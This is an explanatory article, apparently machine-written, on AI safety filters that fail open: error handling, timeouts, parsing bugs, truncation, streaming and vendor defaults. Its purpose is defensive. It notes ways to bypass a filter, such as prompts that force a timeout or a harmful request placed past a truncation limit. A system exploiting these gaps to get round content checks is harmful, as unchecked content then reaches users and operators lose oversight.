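# Keeping a failed AI safety filter from approving responses

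## What does it mean for a safety filter to fail open?

A safety filter, which vendors often call a guardrail, is a component of an AI service that checks a prompt or a response and returns a verdict before the service delivers anything. The filter can crash, time out or return a result that the rest of the service cannot read. When this happens, the service fails open if it lets the content through and fails closed if it withholds it.

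The code around a safety filter determines whether it fails open, although people usually attribute the behaviour to the filter itself. A crashed filter can't approve or block a response, so the code that called it either releases the response or withholds it. Sometimes the outcome depends on a line that someone wrote without considering crashes.

### One message through a chat service

Suppose someone asks a chat service about combining two medicines. The service's server sends a copy of the message to an input filter, which is typically a separate program and often on another machine, and waits. If the filter approves, the server passes the message to the language model, which writes a response. The server then sends the response to an output filter and waits again. The release gate is the single point in the software that content must pass through to reach the user, and the response should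 go through it only after the output filter approves.

Real services run safety filters at different points. *SoK* (2025) surveys filters against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and groups the filters by whether they act before the input reaches the model, during the model's computation or after the output. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a filter that screens each prompt before the model processes it. The assistant in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) has checks at every stage. It classifies the input for safety and eligibility, validates the model's calls to outside tools while the model is working, and examines the finished text for bad references, wrong format and risky phrasing. One message can therefore go through half a dozen checks, any of which may fail to return a verdict.

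How likely a filter is to fail depends partly on how it works. *SoK* distinguishes fixed rules, trained classifiers and filters that use another language model as the judge. A short list of rules inside the server has little that can break. A second language model on another machine adds a network connection, a queue, a time limit and a reply that the server has to parse.

### Approve, block and unknown

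A verdict has three possible values: *approve* if the check finished and found no violation, *block* if it finished and found one, and *unknown* if it did not finish or the server could not read its answer. Programmers easily leave out *unknown* because a crashed filter sends nothing, so the calling code has to detect the missing answer and record the verdict itself.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) gives a usable list of what belongs under this heading. It describes a filter that stops programmers from leaking confidential data in the prompts they send to AI coding tools, and it names these conditions:

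- The classifier does not respond within the time limit, ten seconds by default.
- The response is not valid JSON (the structured text format that the software expects) or contains no recognised decision.
- The network fails, the filter's login credentials do not work, or the service is down.
- The response contains a decision value that the software does not know.

PolicyGuard blocks the prompt in all of these cases. The stated reason is that a missed leak exposes data irreversibly, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer.

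If a system blocks a response because the filter's verdict is unknown but logs only "blocked", an operator cannot tell a wave of bad prompts from a broken network cable. The assistant in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* logs what triggered each fallback to a more cautious response. It also separates infrastructure failures, such as timeouts, from policy failures, such as having no eligible action to offer. This separation is useful because different teams have to fix the two kinds of failure.

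An unknown verdict also differs from an uncertain one. PolicyGuard's classifier can return REVIEW as well as ALLOW and BLOCK, and many classifiers return a score that may fall close to the threshold. A REVIEW verdict or a borderline score still gives some information about the content, because the filter has processed it. An unknown verdict gives none, so the server can't distinguish a timeout on a soup recipe from a timeout on instructions for a nerve agent.

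A safety filter can fail open visibly or silently. In a visible failure, the service could deliver an unchecked response, mark it as unchecked in the log and alert an engineer, who could run the check later. In a silent failure, the result looks the same as a genuine approval, so an engineer has no sign that the check failed. Mend's *Error handling*, a documentation page for a guardrail library, gives an example of how a visible failure can become silent. When a check breaks under the library's default setting, the result contains `enforcement_triggered=False`, meaning no violation, and `execution_failed=True`. An application that reads only the first field will treat the broken check as a pass.

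### Wrong verdicts, missing verdicts and degraded filters

"The filter failed" can describe three quite different events, and they call for different repairs.

A filter can work as designed and still misjudge content. *COGNIT-Guard* reports that a classifier built on word counts reached only 53.29% accuracy on SafetyBench-ZH, a Chinese-language safety test unlike the data it had learned from. The paper also describes filters that block legitimate professional questions because they resemble harmful ones. In both cases the filter returned a verdict and the server acted on it, so fixing these errors takes a better filter, and whether the service fails open or closed makes no difference.

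A filter may also not run at all. Its quality is then irrelevant, and whether the response gets through depends on what the surrounding code does when it has no verdict from the filter.

Degraded filters are the awkward case. They are slow, partly broken or misconfigured, and may or may not still return verdicts. An overloaded filter might finish checking short messages but time out on long ones, leaving some verdicts unknown. A filter that started up with an empty list of rules is worse, because it responds promptly, in the right format, and approves everything. A policy of failing closed doesn't protect against this, since no error reaches the code that would apply it.

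### Two principles from 1975

The reasoning behind failing closed is much older than language models. In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for protecting information in computers, two of which are directly relevant to safety filters.

Saltzer and Schroeder described the principle of *fail-safe defaults*, which they credited to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier. Under this principle, a system should base access on permission rather than exclusion, denying access by default and identifying the conditions under which to allow it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can never use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency.

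They based their argument on how people discover mistakes. If a mechanism that grants permission has a bug, it tends to refuse people who should get in, and they complain. A bug in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let in those it should have kept out, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

A chat service can deliver a response unless the filter objects, or deliver it only if the filter has approved it. While the filter is healthy, the two rules behave identically because every response is either approved or blocked, so ordinary testing will not distinguish them. When the verdict is unknown, the first rule delivers the response and the second withholds it. Users report within minutes when the second rule stops a chatbot from responding, but under the first rule, a user who receives an unchecked but harmless response has nothing to report.

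The other principle, *complete mediation*, requires the system to check every access to every object. A strict rule at the release gate achieves little if some responses bypass the gate. Saltzer and Schroeder explicitly included start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, which are the periods when a filter is most likely to be missing. They were also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, since the permission might have changed. In a chat service, the principle covers the retry after a dropped connection, the stored response that the server reuses, and the first seconds after a restart, when the model may be ready before the filter is.

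Saltzer and Schroeder thought both principles served best as warnings, not absolute rules, and that a violation was a reason to review the design carefully. This allows a service to fail open on purpose, as several large platforms document that they do, when blocking would cause serious enough problems.

### How security catalogues classify the weakness

The standard label for failing open today is CWE-636. It is an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software flaw types that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. *CWE-636* covers products designed to respond to an error by falling back to a state less secure than other available options. In a revision of 28 October 2026, MITRE shortened the entry's name to "Not Failing Securely" and moved "Failing Open" to a list of alternate terms, so older documents use a longer title.

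Under this definition, a fallback is a weakness only if a more secure option was available. A chat service nearly always has one, since the server can decline to deliver the response. MITRE attributes the weakness to a wish to "fail functional", meaning to keep the product running and so save on administration and support. The minimum consequence it lists is a false sense of security among administrators, which fits a filter that fails and silently lets responses through.

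MITRE gives an example from computer networks. A switch normally uses a table of addresses to send traffic only to the machine it is meant for. When the table overflows, some switches broadcast the traffic to every machine instead, and an attacker can cause this deliberately by filling the table with false addresses. Similarly, if an AI service fails open and a very long or oddly formatted prompt can make its filter time out, a user can bypass the filter by sending such a prompt.

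Public records show little about how common this is. MITRE noted in 2008 that design flaws of this type are hard to fix and that companies rarely report them, so most published vulnerabilities involve coding errors.

*The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), a well-known ranking from the non-profit OWASP, also includes CWE-636. It falls under a new category, A10, "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", which groups 24 CWE entries on "improper error handling, logical errors, failing open" and related problems. OWASP chose eight of the ten categories using test data from more than 2.8 million applications and the other two using a survey of practitioners.

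MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists 24 entries, which vary in how closely they relate to the filter problem. Code that ignores a return value, code that detects an error and does nothing, and a set of conditions with no default case are all closely related. Others, such as division by zero or error messages that reveal sensitive information, have little to do with it. Some entries are also broader than others. CWE-636, for example, is a subtype of CWE-755, "Improper Handling of Exceptional Conditions", which is also on the list. MITRE took the entries directly from OWASP and plans to work with OWASP on improving them. A10 is good evidence that the profession takes badly handled errors seriously, but it does not measure how many applications or AI filters fail open.

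### "Fail-safe" can mean either policy

The term "fail-safe" is unreliable in product documentation because sources use it with opposite meanings. *Countermind* (2025), a proposed security architecture for language models, uses it to mean fail-closed, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder, so the system rejects the request if a component crashes. In OpenAI's documentation for its Guardrails library, "Fail-Safe Mode (Default)" means that when a check cannot run, the system continues and returns `tripwire_triggered=False`, the value that signals no objection. The strict alternative, "Fail-Secure Mode", raises an error. Mend's library uses both names the same way.

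"Fail-safe" can mean failing open or failing closed, depending on where the danger lies. A fail-safe electric lock releases when the power goes out so that people can leave a burning building, while a fail-secure lock stays shut. "Safe" there refers to the people inside. With a safety filter, the danger is in what gets out, and a customer who selects "fail-safe" to be cautious may get the permissive setting. The terms "fail open" and "fail closed" avoid this ambiguity.

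### An imaginary service

To show the size of these effects, this example uses a hypothetical service that produces 10 million responses a day, of which 0.1% violate its policy. Its output filter catches 95% of violations when running and is unavailable 0.5% of the time. The example ignores false alarms and assumes that violations arrive evenly through the day.

| Per day | Filter running | Filter unavailable | Total |
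|---|---|---|---|
| Responses produced | 9,950,000 | 50,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Violating responses produced | 9,950 | 50 | 10,000 |
| Violations delivered if the service fails open | 497.5 | 50 | 547.5 |
| Violations delivered if the service fails closed | 497.5 | 0 | 497.5 |

Failing closed blocks 50 violations a day, but it does so by withholding all 50,000 responses produced while the filter is down, nearly all of them harmless. The filter lets through about ten times as many violations by misjudging them while it is working normally. A degraded filter could let through far more. If a wrong setting cut the catch rate of a constantly running filter from 95% to 50%, 5,000 violations would reach users every day, even though the filter never returned an unknown verdict.

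Failing open can matter even when its average effect is small. An unavailability of 0.5% could mean about seven minutes every day or one outage of nearly 44 hours in a year. During such an outage, a service that fails open delivers about 417 violations an hour, compared with about 21 when the filter is working. The assumption of even arrival is also optimistic, because it leaves out users who discover that the filter is down or who have found a prompt that brings it down.

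## How does an error become an approval?

When a failed safety filter silently approves responses, the cause is usually code that looks reasonable. The invented function below, for example, sends one message to a safety filter and returns either "allowed" or "blocked".

```
 1  function check(message):
 2      violations = []
 3      try:
 4          reply = ask_filter(message.text[:2000], time_limit=2, max_tokens=200)
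 5          if reply.startswith("{"):
 6              result = parse_json(reply)
 7              if result.get("flagged"):
 8                  violations = result.get("categories", [])
 9          elif reply and "safe" not in reply:
10              violations = ["unspecified"]
11      except Timeout:
12          return "allowed"
13      except AnyError as error:
14          log(error)
15      if violations:
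16          log(violations)
17          if settings.get("enforce"):
18              return "blocked"
19      return "allowed"
```

Line 4 sends the first 2,000 characters of the message to the filter, waits up to two seconds for a reply and limits the reply to 200 tokens (word fragments). The filter normally replies in JSON, with a field `flagged` that is true or false and a list of `categories` such as "weapons". Lines 9 and 10 handle the occasional reply in plain words. The `get` command looks up a field. If the field is absent, it returns nothing or a stated default. The lines under `except` run only if something under `try` goes wrong. In this example, the server also logs the value that the function returns for each message.

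A programmer who tests this function will see it correctly return "allowed" for a soup recipe and "blocked" for bomb instructions. But it can still let unchecked content through in nine ways. In seven, the calling code receives "allowed", just as it would after a real approval. The other two, streaming and a check that never runs or never blocks, depend partly on the code around the function.

### Errors and timeouts

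Suppose the filter's login credentials expire. Line 4 raises an error, line 13 catches it and line 14 writes it to the error log. The function then continues with an empty list of violations, skips lines 16 to 18 and returns "allowed" at line 19. The log of verdicts, however, shows a steady run of approvals.

OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library gives an invalid model name as an example of an error that the library tolerates by default. A misspelt name is worse than an outage because it would break the check on every request from the day of installation. The sample program on the same page prints the model's response unless it catches the exception that signals a violation, and by default a broken check doesn't raise an exception.

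Timeouts are harder to notice because programmers expect them. Whoever wrote line 12 may have reasoned that the filter had found no violation within two seconds, but that was only because it had not finished. The function logs no error, and the verdict log records the timeout as an approval. A graph of response times can also mislead, because no check takes longer than two seconds, so an overloaded filter just looks busy.

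According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request to an AI model on its Azure cloud completes without filtering if the filter is down or too slow. The application receives HTTP status 200, the web's code for success, and an ordinary `finish_reason`, the field that records why the text ended. The only sign of the failure is an error object inside another field, `content_filter_results`. Microsoft advises developers to check for this object, but an application that reads only the status code and the finish reason will miss it.

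*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of the damage AI agents do while carrying out tasks, treats timeouts the opposite way. If a database query that verifies an agent's work takes more than 30 seconds, the software records the verification as failed. A slow database can therefore make an agent look worse than it was, but it cannot cause unverified work to pass.

### Empty lists and missing fields

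Line 2 creates an empty list of violations before the filter has received anything. If the list is empty at line 15, the filter may have checked the message and found nothing, or it may have crashed before replying. It may also have set `flagged` to true without naming a category, in which case line 8 substitutes an empty list and the function approves a message that the filter rejected. The log shows "allowed" in all three cases, and line 16 writes nothing when the list is empty, so there is no further detail to distinguish them.

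*No Task Fails Every Time* reports two near misses in its own software. An empty or absent list of test runs would have received a default label that counted as clean, and a typo in a configuration file could have silently dropped one of the checks and turned a failure into a pass. Neither affected the results (none of the 76 checks had a mismatched name), and the researchers have since added code that stops on either condition. They found both problems only because they looked for places where a future change could fail silently.

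A filter can avoid the ambiguity by stating when it finds no violations. The filter model in *AdaGuard* (2026) returns the identifiers of the rules that a text violates. If there are none, it writes a reserved marker, NR, so a blank reply can't be mistaken for a finding of no violations.

A missing field causes a similar problem at line 7. If the reply has no field called `flagged`, `get` returns nothing, which the `if` statement treats as false. This could happen if the vendor renames the field in an update, or if the filter service is over its usage limit and replies with `{"error": "too many requests"}`. That reply is valid JSON, so line 6 parses it without raising an error, and the function returns "allowed". The error log stays empty.

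Some filters leave fields out on purpose, so programmers can't treat every missing field as a fault. The prompt in NVIDIA's *Check Harmful Content with Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard 8B V3 NIM* tells the filter to omit the list of categories if everything is safe, and to omit the response rating if there is no response to rate. A missing response rating is therefore normal when the filter checks only a prompt, but a serious problem when it checks a response.

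In Microsoft's default format, a response that passes all filters carries no moderation details. In Microsoft's examples, the unfiltered response has an extra field that the clean one lacks. If software between the service and the application removed fields it didn't recognise, the two would look identical. Developers can enable annotations to get a more explicit result to test for. According to Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*, the response then includes a severity level for each category of harm, and one possible level is "safe".

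### Misreading the filter's words

Line 9 is supposed to block any plain-language reply that does not contain the word "safe". But "unsafe" ends in "safe", so the function approves the message when the filter replies "unsafe". The bug can go unnoticed in testing for a long time because the filter usually replies in JSON and the program rarely reaches this line. The function correctly blocks "UNSAFE", because the check looks for "safe" in lower case. When the bug occurs, the log records "allowed", and only the filter's raw reply, if someone stored it, would show the mistake.

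NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers* documents a keyword-based parser. A reply containing "safe" counts as safe, one containing "unsafe" or "yes" counts as unsafe, and one containing "no" counts as safe. Because "unsafe" contains "safe", it matches the first two rules, and the outcome depends on which one the code tests first. The rules for "yes" and "no" work only if the prompt asks whether the content breaks a policy, and NVIDIA warns developers to change the logic if they ask something else. If the prompt asked "Is this acceptable?", the parser would count "no" as safe and approve whatever the filter rejected.

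The order of tests also matters in research code. *Context Over Content* (2026), a study of AI models that grade other models' answers, uses a parser that searches for UNSAFE before SAFE because the first word contains the second. If neither word appears, the parser tries longer patterns such as "not safe", then looks for a numerical score, and finally uses another language model. This extracted a verdict from all 18,240 judgments, but that doesn't mean every verdict was correct. For example, a verdict line reading "not safe" would match SAFE in the first step and never reach the pattern designed for it.

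Some replies contain no verdict. A filter that is itself a language model may decline to discuss the content, and this seems more likely when the content is extreme. The parser in *BioFirewall* (2026), a biosecurity filter for AI agents that design genomes, has a separate label for these refusals. It also scans malformed replies for "refuse", "flag" and "allow", in that order, so a reply containing several of them gets the strictest reading. If it finds none, it records no verdict, and one of the paper's experiments counts the case as if the filter had raised no alarm. The paper warns readers to keep this in mind when they see a low detection rate. A live service that followed the same rule would release the content.

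An empty reply gets through line 9 for a different reason. With `elif reply and`, the function searches the reply only if there is one, a common precaution against crashing on blank text. When the reply is blank, the function adds nothing to the list and returns "allowed".

Filters that reason before answering are prone to this. NVIDIA's *Content Safety* explains that these models spend output tokens on reasoning first, so a low limit can run out before the verdict. The model then returns empty content with the finish reason "length". NVIDIA's library allows 1,024 tokens by default and its example for a reasoning filter sets 2,048, while the function above allows 200. A convoluted message probably takes more reasoning than a simple one, so the filter may be more likely to run out of tokens on the messages that most need a verdict.

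The request to the filter succeeds, the network reports no error and the bill shows that the filter generated text. Only the finish reason indicates the problem, and the function never checks it. NVIDIA's library logs a warning and passes the empty text to its parser, which typically treats it as unsafe. Another of its parsing functions returns "harmful" if it can't find the value it needs. The same empty reply can therefore lead to a block or an approval, depending on a few words of parsing code.

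### A filter that appeared to block nothing

Code can also misread a filter's verdict when it reads token probabilities instead of the written reply. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a program can compare the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" at the point where the verdict should appear. This takes a single pass through the model and always produces an answer, even if the model would have written neither word.

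In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used this method on two openly available filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They wanted to know why filters miss harmful requests that are disguised, for example in a cipher. The filter may fail to decode the request, or it may represent the harmful content internally and still return "safe". The researchers ran 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts under each disguise and counted a prompt as blocked when the filter scored "unsafe" higher than "safe".

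At one stage, the program measured a block rate of zero for a filter that blocks almost everything, because it read the probabilities at the first token and the filter wrote two line breaks before its verdict. In a made-up example, the line break might have a probability of 0.9999 at that position, "safe" 0.00002 and "unsafe" 0.00001. The program would choose "safe" because its probability is higher, but neither probability has anything to do with the content, since the filter has not reached its verdict yet.

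Zhang and colleagues now add the two probabilities and report the average sum for every run. At the right position, the sum should be close to 1, since the filter is about to write one of the two words. With the numbers above, it would be 0.00003. They treat a sum far from 1 as a formatting failure and draw no conclusion from comparing the two probabilities. They also had to include the space before the label when looking it up, because a model's vocabulary can have separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front of it.

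This was a measurement error in research code, which the researchers caught, and it released no responses to users. But a live service that reads verdicts from probabilities could make the same mistake, and would approve everything. There would be no exception, timeout or blank reply, and the service would have a precise-looking score to log for each message.

### A verdict on part of the message

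In the cases so far, the filter's verdict was missing or the program misread it. Line 4 creates a different problem, because the filter's verdict may be correct but cover only part of what the model receives. The function sends the filter only the first 2,000 characters, so if a user puts a harmful request at the end of a long document, the model receives it unchecked.

*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) measured how much of a filter's input a length limit can remove. The filter's standard text encoder, which turns text into numbers for comparison, ignores everything after 256 tokens. In one test, the filter had to detect made-up answers. Each input contained a source passage, then a question, then the answer to check. The limit cut off the question and answer in more than 60% of inputs between 257 and 1,000 tokens long, and in every longer input. In those cases,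 the encoder processed only text from the source passage.

The function sends the filter only `message.text`, so an attached photograph of a page of instructions never reaches the filter, although a model that accepts images will process it. If the user sends the photograph without a caption, the filter receives an empty message and correctly reports no violation. Some gaps of this kind are stated exclusions. Microsoft's content filtering covers the models it sells directly on Azure, except for what goes through audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text.

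Logs are least helpful here because the filter ran, finished in time and returned a readable approval. An engineer would have to compare what the filter received with what the model received to notice the problem, and few logs record both.

### Text that reaches the user before the verdict

The last two faults involve the code that calls `check`. Many chat services stream a response, which means that they show it piece by piece while the model is still writing. The calling code might look like this:

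```
20  function answer(prompt):
21      if check(prompt) == "blocked":
22          return refusal_message
23      response = new_message()
24      for piece in model.stream(prompt):
25          send_to_user(piece)
26          response.text += piece
27      if settings.get("check_output"):
28          if check(response) == "blocked":
29              send_to_user("This response is no longer available.")
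```

Line 25 sends each piece to the user, and line 28 checks the whole response afterwards, so even a perfect filter can't withhold anything. The log will show the filter's verdict correctly as "blocked", but this is misleading because the user has already received the text. The calling code receives the same verdict, with nothing to indicate a problem. If the filter crashes at line 28, failing closed comes too late to have any effect.

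Commercial products let developers trade safety for speed in this way. In NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming*, the `stream_first` setting, which is on by default, sends text to the user immediately and checks it afterwards. The library checks in chunks of 200 tokens by default, or very roughly 150 English words, and carries over 50 tokens from the previous chunk to give the filter some context. If the filter then flags a chunk, the stream ends with an error message, but NVIDIA notes that the user keeps any text that has already arrived. Turning the setting off makes the library check each chunk before sending it, which adds some delay.

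OpenAI's library has the opposite default. According to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, the application waits for every check to finish unless the developer turns streaming on, in which case output checks run alongside the stream and violating text may briefly appear. That text can be deleted from a screen, but a program that receives the stream can keep all of it. Amazon's cloud service offers both modes, and AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that chunks sent in asynchronous mode may contain inappropriate content until the scan completes.

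Checking each chunk before release avoids sending text without a verdict, but early chunks still go out before the filter has processed the rest of the response. The user may already have a harmless-looking first half when the second half makes its meaning clear.

### Checks that never run or never block

If nobody has added `check_output` to the settings, line 27 reads the missing entry as false and skips the output check. The filter may be installed and working, but it never receives a response to check. The log has no entry for the output check, so it contains no false approval. A dashboard that counts blocked responses shows zero, just as it would if every response were harmless.

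Defaults can produce the same gap. Kong's software sits between applications and AI models, and its *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes an add-on that sends text to Amazon's filter. By default, the add-on checks only input, and a customer who wants to check responses has to change the `guarding_mode` setting. Other filters aren't meant for responses at all. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a family of filter models for prompts, with response checking planned for a later release. A team that knows only that it has installed "a guardrail" could easily miss either limit.

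To run a check with NVIDIA's library, a developer has to define the filter model, list the check under input or output, and supply its prompt. If the prompt is missing, the library raises an error as soon as it loads the configuration, so the developer finds out before any user sends a message. The dangerous steps are those a developer can omit and still have the program start normally.

Line 17 has a related weakness. If the `enforce` setting is missing or false, the function returns "allowed" even after the filter has found a violation and line 16 has logged it. Teams use this log-only mode for good reasons, such as counting false alarms before a new filter starts blocking people, but they may never switch it off. A log full of detected violations looks like evidence that the filter works, and a reader may not realise that the service delivered every response it flagged.

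Mend's library is log-only by default. According to Mend's *Enforcement*, it returns violations as results and raises an exception only if the developer sets `suppress_enforcement=False`, a confusing double negative. Microsoft's platform also lets customers stop a filter from blocking but keep its annotations.

A program can ignore a verdict even without such a setting. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how 40 popular open-source AI agents use language models' replies. One of them, Skyvern, operates a web browser and has a policy check that decides whether the agent may click on something. In tests, the check denied the click every time, but the code that performs clicks never reads the decision. Testing the policy check on its own would not have revealed this problem.

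### Objections and approvals

The function returns "blocked" only at line 18. For it to get there on the usual path, the filter must reply within two seconds, the reply must be readable, `flagged` must be present and true, the list must name at least one category, and the `enforce` setting must be on. If any of these conditions fails, the function returns "allowed", which line 19 does unconditionally.

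The code checks for an objection when it should check for an approval, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's distinction between exclusion and permission. A crash, a timeout, a blank reply and a renamed field all let the message through because none of them contains an objection. A function that required an approval would withhold the message in all four cases, even if the programmer had foreseen none of them.

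The calling code repeats the mistake at lines 21 and 28, where it tests whether the result equals "blocked". Even if `check` returned "unknown" after a crash, the service would carry on as before, because "unknown" does not equal "blocked". That test has to change everywhere the calling code uses the verdict.

Weng and colleagues found the same structure in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. It has an optional check that uses a language model to judge whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. The code allows the action if the request to the model fails, or if the reply is empty or can't be parsed. Five of the six paths through the code allow the action. Two later safeguards would refuse the action if the check reported an error, but the check returns an ordinary ALLOW instead, so neither safeguard is triggered.

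STORM, a research tool in the same study, shows that careful error handling is not enough. It prompts a model to judge whether a user's topic is appropriate and to reply with exactly "Yes." or "No." If the request raises an error, STORM fails closed by rejecting the topic. But if a reply arrives, the code checks only whether it begins with "No", so STORM fails open on unexpected replies, approving the topic even when the reply is a lower-case "no" or a refusal to answer.

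Weng and colleagues compared what each program should verify about its language-model calls with what it does verify, and found fail-open handling at 128 of 496 calls, in 30 of the 40 agents. Most of these calls have nothing to do with safety filtering, and the consequences were usually minor. Of the 146 faults in this group, only 23 involved a model output that could cause harm, and correcting the fault would have made the attack harder in just one of those. However, that estimate leaves out faults that need a non-default setting, and safety checks are often off by default.

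Some test software for AI agents already applies the stricter rule. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with files and office tools, labels a run SAFE only if no warning sign appeared and the surviving records are good enough to support that verdict. If no warning sign appeared but the records are inadequate, it labels the run Inconclusive. A warning sign still counts if an inessential record is later lost.

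Checking for an approval does not fix everything in the example. If a filter receives only the first 2,000 characters of a message, its approval is genuine but covers only those characters, so the program must also check what the approval covers. The check at line 28 also cannot recall text that line 25 has already sent.

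## What do current AI platforms do when their filter fails?

When their filter fails, some AI platforms deliver the unchecked content and others withhold it. The example function approved messages by accident, but most of the behaviour described here is documented policy. Customers can't safely guess the policy, because two filters in the same product may have opposite defaults. Vendors also revise their documentation, so the dates below show which version each description comes from.

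### Platforms that deliver unchecked content

As the previous section described, Microsoft's Azure cloud still returns the response when its filter fails. In April 2026, Microsoft gave no reason for this policy and described no setting that would make Azure withhold the response, so customers have to handle this in their own software.

Microsoft's newer documentation doesn't settle whether the policy still applies. As of June 2026, Microsoft's guide to configuring guardrails in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, covers wrong settings but not outages. For example, a request that names a nonexistent guardrail returns the error `InvalidContentFilterPolicy`. Microsoft's overview of the same system has troubleshooting advice for a guardrail that doesn't take effect or blocks too much, but not for one that is down.

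Google also fails open on its own platform. Its filter service, Model Armor, can screen prompts before they reach Google's Gemini models and responses before they reach the application. In its October 2026 version, Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* lists three conditions under which the platform skips this screening and continues with the request:

- Google doesn't offer Model Armor in the region where the platform is running.
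- Model Armor is temporarily unreachable.
- An error occurs within Model Armor.

Google acknowledges that this can expose unscreened prompts and responses. It says the purpose is high availability, so that a connection failure in the filter doesn't stop the customer's application. That reason fits a brief outage better than it fits the first condition, under which an application could run without screening indefinitely.

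In the mode that blocks violations, the integration still reports missing permissions and exhausted quotas to the customer, and a request fails if it names a template (a saved set of filter rules) that doesn't exist in the region. Customers can fix these problems themselves, unlike an outage.

Google describes no response field that marks a skipped check. Customers have to enable Google's logging service to see any screening results. An operator could then search the logs for requests that have no result.

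The Gemini platform also has built-in safety filters, but they may not help during a Model Armor outage. The platform ignores them if a request names a Model Armor template, so if the Model Armor check is skipped, the only remaining safeguard is probably the model's own training. Customers can instead apply Model Armor to a whole project through "floor settings". The platform then runs both kinds of filter if the customer has configured both, and the built-in ones would presumably keep working while Model Armor was down.

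### What an Azure client has to check

Azure sends the client (the program calling it) a different signal for each outcome. If the filter blocks the prompt, the client gets HTTP status 400, which signals an error. If the filter blocks the response, the status is 200 and the `finish_reason` is `content_filter`. If the filter didn't run, the response looks like an ordinary success except that it includes an error object with the code `content_filter_error`.

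In October 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* placed that object in a field called `content_filter_result`. By April 2026, the documented name was `content_filter_results`, with an added "s".

At least one real response contained both fields. On Microsoft's forum, henry_coding101 (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*, posted output from the model GPT-4o mini. Shortened and reordered, the relevant part was:

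```
"finish_reason": "stop",
"content_filter_results": {},
"content_filter_result": {"error": {"code": "content_filter_error"}}
```

The error is under the old name, and the field with the new name is empty. A client that follows the April 2026 documentation would look in `content_filter_results`, find no error and release the response.

The text in this case was a harmless explanation of clapping. But the user had been trying to block a Cantonese term for self-harm, and the blocklist worked on prompts but not on responses. The same output contained complete results for the prompt, with all four harm categories rated "safe", and a client could mistake them for the response's results. This is a single report from January 2025, and Microsoft may have changed the format since.

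A client can avoid depending on the field's name if it looks for evidence of an approval as well as for an error:

1. Confirm that the status is 200 and that the finish reason is not `content_filter`.
2. Look for an `error` object under both field names, and treat one as an unknown verdict.
3. Require a result for each category that the filter should have checked (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, in the standard set), with `filtered` set to false.
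4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for every alternative if the client asked for several responses, because each has its own results.

The empty field in the forum post would fail the third step even if the programmer did not know the older name. The step works only if Azure returns results for content that passes the filter. According to Microsoft's June 2026 guide, Azure does this in all scenarios with version 2024-02-01 of its programming interface and with any preview version from 2023-06-01 on. A client that streams responses also has to hold back the text until the results arrive.

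### Platforms that withhold unchecked content

Unity AI Gateway, a beta product from the data and AI company Databricks, fails closed. It uses a second language model to evaluate prompts and responses. According to *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, which Databricks last updated on 29 May 2026, the gateway blocks the request if the evaluator fails, times out or returns output the gateway can't parse. Databricks' stated reason is that a temporary fault in the evaluator shouldn't allow anyone to bypass safety and privacy policies.

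The gateway also returns an error that identifies what went wrong. A genuine violation produces HTTP status 400 and a message naming the guardrail that blocked the content. A timeout produces `DEADLINE_EXCEEDED`, a permissions problem in the evaluator produces `PERMISSION_DENIED`, and failures without a specific code produce `INTERNAL_ERROR`. Each failure message names the guardrail that failed, so an operator can tell blocked content from a broken filter.

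Users may wait for that error, because the gateway allows each guardrail two 15-second attempts. Customers can reduce failures by configuring a backup model, which takes over when the first evaluator is overloaded or returns a server error.

This policy makes small configuration mistakes obvious. The gateway automatically gives the evaluator instructions on reply format, and Databricks warns that adding others, such as "respond with YES or NO", breaks the parsing. A customer who missed the warning would probably see the gateway block request after request and soon investigate.

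Failing closed protects only the text that the evaluator receives. The gateway sends the evaluator the latest user message or the model's response, and leaves out images, audio, earlier turns and the data in tool calls. It rejects requests for several alternative responses if the customer has set up an output guardrail.

Two smaller products have similar defaults. If the evaluator for output checks is unavailable, LangWatch's gateway replaces the response with a 503 error ("service unavailable") so that the user never receives unchecked text. Customers can reverse this default, and LangWatch gives best-effort redaction on low-stakes traffic as a suitable case. Acteon, a gateway that checks actions before carrying them out, now fails closed by default. According to Penserai's documentation, it denies the action if the evaluator times out, hits a rate limit, returns an HTTP error or sends a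 reply that isn't valid JSON. The recorded reason begins with "LLM guardrail unavailable", which distinguishes these denials from denials for real violations.

### One gateway with opposite defaults

LiteLLM is a gateway that connects applications to many vendors' models and safety filters. Each filter has its own integration, and the integrations don't share a default for what happens when a filter fails.

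LiteLLM fails closed when it uses Google's filter, Model Armor. In November 2026, LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor* listed `fail_on_error` as true by default, which makes a request fail if Model Armor returns an error. Google's own platform fails open with the same filter, so the difference lies entirely in the calling code.

LiteLLM fails open with Cygnal, a filter from the AI security company Gray Swan. Cygnal returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the content is to violate a policy. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, as of December 2026, is unusually precise about which replies count as a verdict. The reply has to be a JSON object with no error reported and a numerical score from 0 to 1. LiteLLM treats everything else as a failed check, including:

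- a timeout or an HTTP error
- a missing or empty score
- a score in the form of text or a true/false value
- a score below 0 or above 1
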